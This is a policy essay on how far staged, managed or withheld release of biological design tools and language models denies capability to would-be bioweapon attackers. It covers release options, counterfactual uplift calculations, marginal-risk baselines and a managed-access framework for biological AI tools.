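# Staged and withheld release of biological design tools and language models: how much it denies to determined actors

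## What can be released, what can be withheld, and from whom

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide who may use it and in what form. This becomes a security question when the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Two kinds of model raise this concern, biological design tools and language models. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict properties or propose designs. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, give the harmless example of a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules. A language model is a general-purpose model trained mainly on text and code, which people use for tasks such as translating a letter or summarising a document. A language model that also runs tools and works through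 multi-step tasks is called an agent.

Any restriction on these models affects vaccine researchers as well as would-be attackers. It is worthwhile only if it denies attackers something they could not easily get another way. Whether it does depends on which part of the model the developer withholds and who the attackers are.

### The parts of a model

A model consists of code, a training corpus and weights. The code defines the model's structure and how to train it. The training corpus is the data the model learned from. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and together with the code they make up the finished model.

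Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describe what someone can do with each part. The code alone may be enough for a reviewer to judge the developers' ideas, but nobody can get useful predictions out of it. With the corpus as well, a competent person with enough computing power can train a model as good as the original. Someone with the code and the weights can skip the training. They can run the model in private, fine-tune it (train it further on examples they choose), remove the developer's safeguards, and pass copies on.

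A developer who publishes the code and the corpus but withholds the weights is relying on the cost of training to keep others from reproducing the model. That cost is a serious obstacle for the leading language models, which take hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) notes that biological design tools often come from university laboratories, so cost is presumably a much weaker obstacle for many of them. If the corpus is private, the developer can control the model by controlling the data.

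Most downloadable models are released without their training data or training code. The accurate term for these is "open-weight", although people often call any downloadable model "open source".

### From full publication to no release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places release options on a six-level scale, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* uses a similar scale with seven levels. The table below merges some of these levels and adds one for managed downloads, with an example from biology.

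| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Nothing | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted interface (API) | Answers to their requests | The weights, and the power to monitor, refuse and cut off | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | The same, plus further training on their own data | The same | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Managed download | The weights, for users who meet stated criteria | The choice of recipients | AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's protein structure model, for non-commercial researchers |
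| Open-weight release | The weights, for anyone | Often the corpus and the training code | Meta's Llama 4 |
| Full publication | Weights, code and corpus | Nothing of substance | Apertus 1.5, a Swiss language model |

Even a release in the last row can come with a condition on access. Apertus's developers publish its weights and code under a permissive licence and identify every dataset they used, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that anyone who downloads the model must first accept an acceptable-use policy. This requirement does not stop anyone who is willing to lie.

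Withholding part of a model or tool means that nobody outside the developer gets it. Under managed access, the developer admits only users who meet stated criteria, such as having an institutional email address or, for riskier tools, a documented research project. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps over time and decides again before each one, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Solaiman lists staged access as one level of the scale, but it fits awkwardly there because a developer can move in stages through any of the other levels.

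Developers use different forms of release, sometimes for the same model. EvolutionaryScale offers its biological model ESM3 through a hosted interface and gives academic researchers a smaller version to download. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use its protein design tool AlphaProteo. Such restrictions are unusual for biological AI tools, most of which are open-weight. The *International AI Safety Report* cites a survey of 375 of these tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

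Staged release lets developers and defenders watch what happens at each step before the next one, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). A developer may also use the early steps to give defenders a head start. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that having the model early does not help the chosen defenders unless their protection is in place both before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute for the model.

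### Why weights cannot be recalled

On the scale of release options, a developer's control drops sharply once the weights leave its computers. Zhang (2026) compares the developer's position before and after that point in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. A developer who hosts a model can tighten its filters, watch for odd patterns of use, revoke a user's access or shut the service down. Once the public has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this, and it does not know who has copies or what they have done to them.

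Some partial remedies exist after a model is published, but they work best against the users who pose the least risk. A site such as Hugging Face, where developers post models for download, can delete its copy of a model. That stops many casual users, but a motivated person can look for a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Licence terms are weaker still. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence forbade, as a sign that legal terms give little practical security after publication.

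With a managed download, the developer chooses who receives the weights but cannot see what they do with them, and a single leak turns it into an open-weight release. Carter and Butchello therefore suggest that licences for riskier tools should forbid further sharing, or that users should work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents export.

None of this makes a hosted model fully secure. Users find ways around filters, rivals can train an imitation on the model's answers, and thieves could take the weights. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report* warns that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The argument for hosting is the modest one that the developer can correct a mistake. A developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but it can't take back weights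 it has published. Hosting also helps ordinary users. People without the computers or programming skill to run a downloaded model can often use a hosted one, so in some respects the "closed" option reaches more people.

### Who might misuse a model

The standard distinction between the risks of language models and biological design tools comes from Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford. He argued in 2023 that language models enable more people to do biological harm, because they explain existing knowledge to those who lack it, while biological design tools increase the harm experts can do, because they may eventually yield designs worse than anything in nature. Others call these effects "raising the floor" and "raising the ceiling".

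Sandbrink concluded that access controls should work tolerably well against less skilled people, who tend to be opportunistic and are unlikely to get past them. The controls should work less well against skilled and well-resourced actors, who may already have the tools for legitimate work, or have the ability or contacts to get around a restriction. Against these actors he put more hope in intelligence work, law enforcement, international norms and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. On his account, restrictions on biological design tools are least effective against the people the tools help most. He still thought that developers should explore controlled access for some of these tools, partly because he expected language models to make them easier to use.

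That expectation has held up. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, argue that agents have blurred the division because they can operate biological tools for people who could not do so themselves, let experts try many more designs, and may help people alter or build such tools. The *International AI Safety Report* agrees that agents now operate these tools, but notes that there is little research on the effect, particularly on whether novices or experts gain more. Sandbrink's distinction is still useful for examining a given model, but it is a poor way to sort models into two groups.

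"Less skilled" and "sophisticated" are also rather coarse labels for potential attackers. Zhang looked at how twelve AI developers describe attackers in their published safety policies, as of April 2026, and found very little consistency. For chemical, biological and similar weapons, Amazon describes "a non-subject matter expert", Microsoft describes both people with a general science education and experts with doctorates, and Anthropic describes everyone from people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to well-resourced teams. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker.

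Four classes cover most of this range. A novice has little or no training in biology. A trained individual has a relevant degree or laboratory experience but works alone. An organised group has several members, some money and a division of labour. A state programme has institutions, a large budget and years to spend, and it can use intelligence services to obtain what others withhold. Real actors do not fit these classes neatly. Zhang proposes rating six attributes separately (technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time), which makes sense because a group can be strong in one and weak in another.

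The word "determined" can apply to any of the four classes. It is common in this debate, and the Emirati company G42, for instance, refers to "even a determined actor" in its policy without describing one. A determined actor is a person, group or state that intends harm and will keep spending time and money to get past obstacles, whatever its level of skill. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people with sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was as determined as any group on record. It had funds and a lead researcher with a doctorate in virology, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. Sandbrink thinks this was most likely because its staff lacked practical laboratory know-how. Even Iraq's state programme got stuck at a stage for which it owned the equipment.

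Restrictions may therefore still stop some determined actors, such as novices who have no way around them. Commey states the general rule that withholding a model delays only those who lack other routes to the same capability, such as stealing it, imitating it, buying access through a middleman or downloading a competitor's equivalent. A state may have all of these. The rule also applies to defenders, and in Commey's model a restriction can slow poorly funded defenders more than the well-funded adversaries it is aimed at. This result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about how quickly actors can switch to other routes. It does not show that publication is the better choice, since publication also gives the capability to opportunists who had no other route.

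### The H5N1 papers of 2011–12

Biologists had already had a similar dispute over two unpublished studies of whether H5N1 bird flu could begin to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers. It unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

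Board members called this advice unprecedented in the life sciences. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they said they had to consider "the intent and capability of those who wish to do harm" as well as the state of public health defences. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. The government said it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need for them. This was partial withholding, with managed access to the withheld details. In January 2012 the researchers also agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days.

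The board reversed its position at the end of March 2012, after the researchers had revised and clarified their papers and the board had heard unpublished data and a classified briefing. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, subject to further scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority now thought that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the results could help health authorities track the virus, and that secrecy would damage the international cooperation needed to prepare for a pandemic. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper could immediately be used for harm and that its benefits to surveillance would be slow to arrive.

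New evidence was probably only part of the reason. The secure channel still did not exist in March, when the board was still listing it as a critical need. CTV News reported that if the journals had redacted the papers, export control law would have made it impossible to share the missing details. It also reported that one board member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction. With no lawful way to share the details only with vetted readers, the choice was to publish the results for everyone or withhold them from almost everyone, including the health officials who had a use for them.

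The majority and the dissenters disagreed about what a hostile reader could do with the Fouchier paper. In their listed reasons, neither side considered how soon a capable laboratory would have reached the same results without it, although the board expected other laboratories around the world to contemplate similar experiments. Estimating what publication would add requires both that figure and a judgement about the paper.

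## How to calculate what a release adds

What a release adds for one actor depends on three probabilities. Let b be the actor's chance of succeeding at a harmful task without the model or anything equivalent to it, and p its chance with the model. The difference, p − b, is the uplift. The H5N1 board was debating something close to uplift when it asked what a hostile reader could do with the Fouchier paper. Let q be the chance that, if the developer withheld the model, the actor would get an equivalent anyway, for example by downloading a substitute or stealing the weights.

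### The formula and an example

Suppose the developer withholds the model. With probability q the actor gets an equivalent and has a chance p of success. Otherwise it gets nothing and has a chance b. Its overall chance is therefore qp + (1 − q)b. If the developer publishes the model, the actor's chance is simply p. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the counterfactual uplift:

(1 − q)(p − b)

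This formula is simplified for explanation, and none of the works discussed below uses it in this form. It assumes that an equivalent works as well as the original, that the actor would make an attempt regardless, and that defences stay the same.

The table applies the formula to two imaginary groups, with invented numbers. Gains are in percentage points.

| | b | p | Uplift | q | Added by release | q once a public replica exists | Added by release then |
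|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced group | 2% | 5% | 3 | 80% | 0.6 | 95% | 0.15 |
| Small group | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 | 30% | 0.21 | 90% | 0.03 |

The model helps the well-resourced group ten times as much as the small one. Releasing it adds only about three times as much for the well-resourced group as for the small one, because the well-resourced group would probably have found an equivalent anyway. Once somebody has published a replica, withholding the original does little to hinder either group.

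The expected number of extra successful attacks from a release is the sum of the figures for all the actors who might use the model. The number of actors of each kind can matter more than how much each one gains. If there were ten small groups for every well-resourced one, the small groups would together account for 2.1 points and the well-resourced group for 0.6. Multiplying the sum by the harm of a successful attack gives the expected harm. If some actors would do more harm than others, each actor's figure has to be multiplied by the harm that actor would do before the figures are added.

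The calculation needs a further adjustment for models that "raise the ceiling". If a biological design tool leaves a group's chance of success at 2% but doubles the harm a success would do, p − b is zero even though the expected harm has doubled. For such a tool, the calculation has to compare expected harm (chance of success times harm) with and without the tool.

The result is very sensitive to q when q is high, as it is whenever a capability really is "available anyway". For the well-resourced group, lowering q from 95% to 90% doubles what the release adds, from 0.15 to 0.3 points. Probably no one can estimate q to within five points. The quality of the substitute also matters. Suppose the best equivalent the group could get before the replica appears would raise its chance only to 4%, not 5%. Its chance without the release would then be 3.6%, and the release would add 1.4 points instead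 of 0.6. A developer who defends a release by pointing to substitutes should therefore name them and show how well they perform.

### What a delay is worth

Few models stay unique for long. Other developers catch up, methods spread and computing gets cheaper, so q rises with time and withholding a model provides a period of lower risk. If b and p are chances per year, then for the same small group, withholding avoids 0.21 points of risk a year until a public replica appears and 0.03 a year afterwards. Over five years, that adds up to 0.33 points if the replica appears after one year and 0.69 if it appears after three.

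The value of the delay also depends on what defenders do with it. Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to Claude Mythos, a language model that can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and released its model Fable to the public two months later. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, early access gave defenders time to find and strengthen exposed systems. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that wants the US government to do more to get models tested, gives no figures for how much the defenders fixed. A biological equivalent would probably need a longer delay, because software makers can often patch a flaw in weeks, while vaccines usually take much longer to develop.

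### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

The formula has no term for defenders, but publishing a model also shows them what to prepare for and may give them tools to do it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) tried to work out when this help outweighs the help to attackers. They were responding to the argument over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI had held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics, borrowing from computer security, argued that attackers would build their own model anyway and that defenders have to study an attack to stop it. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile.

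These arguments suit software flaws, which the maker can usually fix quickly and completely, often through automatic updates. Attackers are also quite likely to find the same flaw independently. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that other fields lack some or all of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. A centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but not defend against one. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against (HIV still has no vaccine), so research on them may help attackers while giving defenders little they can use.

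Suppose that publishing the model leads to a defence that nobody would otherwise have developed, and that this defence cuts every attacker's chance of success by two-fifths. The imaginary well-resourced group would then have a 3% chance after publication. If the developer withheld the model, that group's chance would be 4.4%, because it would probably obtain an equivalent and face no new defence. Publication therefore reduces the danger from this group by 1.4 percentage points. The imaginary small group's chance would be 0.24% with publication and 0.19% without it, so publication would still make that group slightly more dangerous.

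Publishing to help defenders therefore makes most sense when attackers are likely to get the capability anyway and a good defence is possible. But this assumes that nobody would have developed the defence otherwise, which is a strong assumption. If a developer can produce the same defence by giving a few defenders early access, the defence should not be counted as a benefit of general publication.

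On the attackers' side, Shevlane and Dafoe's framework has two main parts. The first, "counterfactual possession", is whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, and it corresponds to q. The second is whether they can understand the work and supply whatever it leaves out, which largely determines p − b. The actors who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A complete novice gains little because p is hardly higher than b, and a strong state programme gains little because q is close to 100%.

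Which actors a release helps depends on what the developer publishes. A new scientific idea mainly helps skilled groups that could not quite have come up with it themselves. Code helps less skilled groups, since skilled ones could write it after reading the paper. Weights help anyone who can't afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will be bad for security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They based this on the structure of the problem, not on measurements. Their AI examples were mostly about deception, such as criminals faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. The argument applies to biology only to the extent that biological defences are similarly slow or costly, as many are.

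Shevlane and Dafoe would also exclude from q the chance that another research group will soon publish the same work. Suppose two laboratories have equivalent models. Each expects the other to publish, so it puts the small group's q at 90% and calculates that its own release would add only 0.03 points. Both publish. If neither had, q would have stayed at 30%, so together they added 0.21 points. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make.

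They would go further and disregard the argument that a publication adds little to the existing literature. This is harder to accept, because withholding the original will not remove a replica that is already public. Anyone who ignores this when calculating what a release adds will recommend restrictions that only inconvenience people. A replica that a rival might publish next year is different, because the rival may be waiting to see what others do. A developer has good reason to count it only if the rival would publish regardless.

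### Marginal risk in 2024, and what came after

By 2024 the argument had moved on to open-weight language models, and its central term was marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing it. "Foundation model" is a wider term that covers language models and similar general-purpose systems, such as image generators. Anyone who claims that open models increase some danger should:

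1. name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have;
2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that exist without open models;
4. give evidence of what open models add to that risk;
5. say how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

The second step corresponds to b and the fourth to p − b. No step corresponds to q alone, but q enters through the choice of baseline in the fourth step, because Kapoor and colleagues allow comparison with closed models as well as with older technology.

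They applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. The study of biological risk, for instance, did not describe the existing risk or give evidence of marginal risk. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but does not by itself show an increase in risk. They also applied the method to two dangers themselves. They found that open models added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools, but added a lot to the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models let someone without any skill make pictures of a chosen person, sometimes on a phone.

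This result suggests that the framework does more than excuse open models, although several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that develop or distribute them, including Meta and Hugging Face. The framework doesn't specify who has to prove what. If nobody has yet tested whether a model helps attackers, the fourth step is blank, which people who favour openness will take as a reason to publish and those who worry about irreversible mistakes as a reason to wait. Kapoor and colleagues say that the framework cannot settle release decisions, because it has no method for weighing risks against benefits and does not cover unforeseen dangers.

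The US government took up the same idea a few months later. President Biden had ordered a study of open-weight models in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Department of Commerce, carried it out. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceeds the risk from other technology such as search engines and smaller AI models, and goes beyond what previously published weights make possible.

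NTIA could not determine whether the marginal risks of open models outweighed their benefits, and it recommended monitoring the models instead of restricting them. The government would collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. The agency acknowledged that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so evidence that would justify restricting a model may arrive after its release, when restriction no longer works.

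NTIA wanted the government to get some warning by tracking the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in the leading closed models and appearing in open ones. This is a rough measure of how fast q rises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the gap at less than a year, so a government that takes longer than that to agree on a restriction will usually be too late.

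The NTIA report formally covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters (individual weights), while some biological design tools have only a few hundred million. The agency said that any sufficiently capable biological tool deserved discussion, whatever its size. It also stated, in July 2024, that no current model gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices.

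Later work has tried to quantify marginal risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticises company policies that look only at what a model can do, since these often miss how attackers behave and how the harm would come about. It sets out six steps for quantifying harm and tries them on AI-assisted cyberattacks. One advantage of this approach is that researchers can check its predictions against actual losses. If a risk model predicts ten times the baseline damage and yearly losses do not change, the risk model is flawed. Biological attacks are too rare for this check to work well, so estimates of their risk depend more on expert judgement.

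The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing every open-weight release with existing tools and closed models, but notes that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. It also warns that a comparison made on release day can go out of date. Users may fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools, which raises p after the developer has lost control of it. Shevlane and Dafoe saw this with GPT-2, which people dismissed as a danger because its text was hard to steer. Other researchers soon began to solve that problem. A developer should therefore estimate p for the improved versions that others are likely to make.

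According to SecureBio, US policy has not followed NTIA's plan to set thresholds in advance. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a stronger system of model evaluation. But when officials became worried about Fable's safeguards, SecureBio writes, they raised their concerns in informal talks, and the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic shut Fable down worldwide. The department later lifted the restriction but kept the right to reimpose it. These steps were possible only because Fable was a hosted model.

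### The choice of baseline

How much a release adds depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the small group has a 0.1% chance of success using only the internet, 0.3% with the best open model already published, and 0.4% with the new model. The new model adds 0.3 percentage points compared with the internet alone, and 0.1 points compared with the best existing open model.

Studies of uplift usually compare a model with internet search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This is easy to test because researchers can give the model to half of the participants and a search engine to the rest. The comparison measures how much language models help people in general, so it tends to overstate what one more release adds when good open models are already available. The results also become harder to interpret as search engines put AI-written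 answers at the top of the page.

Comparing a release with existing open models comes closer to what a developer needs for a decision, because it shows the difference that particular release would make. Hosted models are harder to include because one with weak filters may be nearly as useful to an attacker as a download, while one that reliably refuses dangerous requests is no substitute. Kapoor and colleagues therefore insist on testing a closed model's safeguards before treating it as the safe alternative. A provider can also repair or withdraw a hosted model, so one with weak filters may raise q only temporarily, whereas a published replica raises it permanently.

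The third possibility is to choose a date, such as the end of 2022, and measure every later release against the tools that existed then. This shows how much danger all the releases since that date have added in total, but it is a poor test for any single release. A developer that published an exact copy of a model already on the internet would fail the test, although the copy would add almost nothing, and every later developer would fail for the same reason. The date is also arbitrary, and a regulator could make the total look larger or smaller by moving it.

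### When small increments add up

If each release is compared only with the last, risk can keep growing while every release passes. Suppose that a regulator allows any release that adds at most 0.2 percentage points to the small group's chance, and that each new open model adds 0.1. After ten models, all of which pass, the chance has risen from 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times its starting value. If the regulator instead measured the total increase since the starting date, the third model would fail, because the increase would by then be 0.3 points.

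*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* makes this objection. It accepts that comparison with other models is useful, but warns that overall risk could grow exponentially if existing models are the only baseline, and it calls comparing each open release with the previous one a "slippery slope". The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises the same worry, that a long series of minor additions could end in the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology without anyone deciding to accept it.

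The incremental comparison is right for an individual developer's decision, because a developer controls only its own release. If nine earlier models have raised the group's chance to 1%, withholding the tenth will not bring it back down, and it makes no sense to blame the tenth developer for all ten increments. But whoever chooses the rule that all ten developers follow should judge it by the total effect of their releases. This is the same problem as with the two laboratories, except that the releases are spread over several years.

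NTIA used marginal risk to avoid treating open models more harshly than equally risky alternatives. But it added that the existence of equally unsafe systems did not alone make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model.

Another reply is that defences improve too. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* observes that a more resilient society could keep marginal risk low even as models get more capable. In the formula, better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of outbreaks and larger medical stockpiles would reduce both b and p, or reduce the harm of a success. How reassuring this is depends on whether these defences are being built fast enough. The report found little concrete evidence on how well such measures work against AI-related harm, and it cites a study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biosecurity. A developer therefore can't assume that defences will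 keep pace.

It makes sense to use two baselines, one for developers and one for governments. A developer can compare its model with what is already available to judge whether withholding it would achieve anything. A government can keep a running total of what releases have added since a fixed date to judge whether they are together leading somewhere it would not have agreed to go. Ordinary safety engineering already works with a total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes how safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people and require that it be reduced to an acceptable level. A release can add very little and still leave the total far above that level. Withholding that release would barely lower the total, so the right response may be outside the model, in screening or vaccines.

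### The benefits on the other side

A developer has to weigh the added harm against what restriction would cost, and four benefits of openness come up repeatedly.

Releasing a model's weights lets scientists repeat experiments on it even after the company retires it. Kapoor and colleagues complain that companies regularly retire closed models, which makes published results impossible to check. Some research also needs the training data, such as a study of whether a model's biases come from that data.

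An open release also lets academics, auditors and journalists look for faults that the developer missed or did not mention. Filters on a hosted model sometimes block this work. For example, they would have blocked researchers who wanted to simulate toxic behaviour online and needed a model that would produce it. Someone is more likely to find a fault when more people look, although Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed.

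Open weights help defensive research for similar reasons. NTIA argued that they let universities and non-profits study how to make models safer, and that they help people who protect computer systems. It also noted that many developers do their most effective cyber defence research internally, so this benefit depends only partly on openness.

Open weights give poorer institutions models that they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 models would have cost around $6 million at early 2024 prices, and anyone could download them. Bengio and colleagues point to open models that people have adapted for languages with few speakers. A hospital can also run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to a company.

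Few of these benefits have been quantified. Kapoor and colleagues cite one measurement, a 2023 index in which developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones. The index measures how much developers disclose, not how many faults outsiders found as a result, and companies that publish their weights may have been more forthcoming to begin with. The $6 million measures what a download saves, but what people did with the download could be worth far more or close to nothing. For replication and defensive research, both Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA rely on examples and argument. NTIA's evidence came largely from 332 public comments and meetings with experts. A developer comparing harms and benefits therefore has to weigh a very uncertain estimate of rare disasters against a list of mostly unquantified benefits.

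The benefits of a release need to be discounted as well as the harms. If a university can use another open model that is nearly as good, withholding this one does it little harm. Anyone who argues that a release is harmless because equivalents are available must also accept that most of its benefits are available without it. The two discounts are not quite equal. Honest researchers will not steal weights or lie on an application, so their q is often lower than a well-resourced attacker's. Refusing everyone access can therefore deny more to these researchers than to the people it is meant to stop. Managed access is an attempt to correct this, and its success depends on how well its criteria distinguish honest applicants from attackers.

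## How biological frameworks assign access

Many developers of biological design tools have promised to guard against misuse. Protein designers, for instance, have published values, principles and commitments for developing AI responsibly in their field. But developers had little guidance on which tools were risky or what to do about them. Carter and Butchello tried to fill that gap with a procedure for managed access. They studied six organisations that had tried or considered restricting access to biological resources, interviewed 15 people about a first version, and discussed a full draft at a workshop in September 2025.

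The procedure has five steps. The developer judges how much the tool's capabilities could aid misuse, looks for three further risk factors, assigns one of four risk levels, decides whether to give users the full model or host it, and checks users accordingly.

### From capabilities to a risk level

For the first step, Carter and Butchello list eight kinds of tool, from protein engineering to the automation of experiments, and describe how someone might misuse each. For example, a tool that predicts how an emerging virus will behave can help vaccine designers, but it could also help someone design a more harmful variant. The developer assesses how far its tool could enable any of these scenarios.

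The developer then considers three factors that could raise the level:

- **New experimental data.** The developer trained or tested the model on fresh laboratory results, not only on public data.
- **Novel designs.** The model can propose working molecules very unlike those in nature. The concern is greater if laboratory tests have confirmed that they work.
- **Generality.** The model works across a wide range of organisms.

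There is no formula for combining these judgements, but the examples show roughly how to weigh them. A large model trained on sequences from across the living world is at Level 2 although it is very general, and nobody has tested its results in a laboratory. A narrow model that redesigns one virus commonly used in gene therapy, and would probably not work on others, is at Level 3. A specific worrying capability apparently counts for more than breadth. This seems right, but two careful developers could still rate the same tool differently. One US national laboratory in the study had consulted biosecurity experts and still found no established method for assessing its tools.

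Carter and Butchello would prefer a full risk assessment covering the difficulties of making a biological weapon, the other resources someone might use alongside the tool, and the likely attackers and their abilities. Most developers lack both the expertise and the money for this, so the five steps are a shortcut that rates the tool and largely leaves out the attacker.

### Who gets the model

The risk level and the form of access together determine who may use the tool. The table lists Carter and Butchello's rules and their example for each risk level.

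| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A predictor of whether proteins interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of protein or genome sequences, untested in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A design tool for one gene-therapy virus | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
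| 4, high | A model of dangerous pathogens, tested against new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

The developer of a tool above Level 1 can apply the less strict user criteria of the level below if it hosts the tool, because hosting lets it keep control.

The protein-interaction predictor scores proteins and does not design anything, so its potential for misuse is very low. The developer can publish the code, data and weights under a permissive licence without checking who uses them.

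The pathogen model has both a worrying capability and new experimental data behind it, so it goes to Level 4. If a researcher at a vaccine institute asks for the weights, the developer checks her email address or telephone number and her affiliation. It confirms her identity, perhaps by video call or from an official document, and looks for publications or other signs that she belongs to the scientific community. If a training course on preventing misuse exists, she should have completed it. Finally, the developer checks her plans against evidence such as a grant document, or speaks to a colleague who knows the project. Her licence forbids her to pass the model on.

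If the developer hosts the model instead, it can skip asking for the project documents, but it should monitor the user's requests. An unusual number or pattern of queries might lead to further checks. Carter and Butchello admit that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

Companies that sell synthetic DNA often ask customers who order risky sequences for a signed approval from their institution's biosafety officer, which is stricter than any check in the framework. Weaker checks are reasonable for a model because it supplies no physical material. But the Level 4 checks would mostly stop people without a plausible position in science. A trained person with a university post and a genuine project could pass all of them and still misuse the model.

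A few interviewees thought that hosting a tool and running basic checks on its users would also help keep out language models and other automated users. Keeping them out has become more important. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, repeats the warning that agents may open specialised tools to more people. A tool's level may therefore have to rise after release, but raising it helps only if the developer still hosts the tool.

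### Whether a public equivalent lowers the level

The framework does not lower a tool's level when an equivalent is already public. Carter and Butchello's steps consider how much a tool could help, which bears on p − b, but they don't account for q, the attacker's chance of getting an equivalent anyway. In the earlier example, a public replica cut what a release added for the small group from 0.21 percentage points to 0.03. The framework would apply the same access rules to two Level 4 tools that differed by that much.

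The new experimental data factor partly makes up for this. A competent group can retrain a model that learned only from public data. If the data came from the developer's own experiments and remain private, the group would have to repeat those experiments. Carter and Butchello call data a key bottleneck and say that tools built on new data "may have unique capabilities", which is a matter of q.

Whether a model was trained on new experimental data is an imperfect guide to how hard it is to replace. A model trained on public data can be hard to replace if training it took unusual skill or an expensive computer. When a model was trained on new data, a second laboratory may run similar experiments and publish its own model, or the developer may publish the data along with its paper. Attackers would then no longer need the developer's model, even though the framework would still count its data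 as new and experimental. Carter and Butchello say that guidance on risk should change as the risks change, which would allow a developer to lower a level for this reason, but they don't say when to do so.

There are some good reasons to leave q out. Most university laboratories could not estimate it, and those that tried might repeat the mistake of the two laboratories in the earlier example, which both published because each expected the other to. Both objections are weaker when an equivalent is already public. In that case, a framework could reasonably allow a lower level if the developer showed that the substitute performs as well on the tasks that matter for misuse. The developer would have to submit this comparison to a confidential review, because publishing it would show attackers which tool to download.

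*AI and biosecurity* (2024), an earlier policy proposal, does take availability into account, at least for data. It proposes that regulators begin with two narrow groups of biological models. The first group is trained on very large amounts of biological data with very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations. The second is trained with less computing on especially sensitive data that are not widely accessible. Models trained on data that anyone can get fall outside the second group, which is a rough allowance for q.

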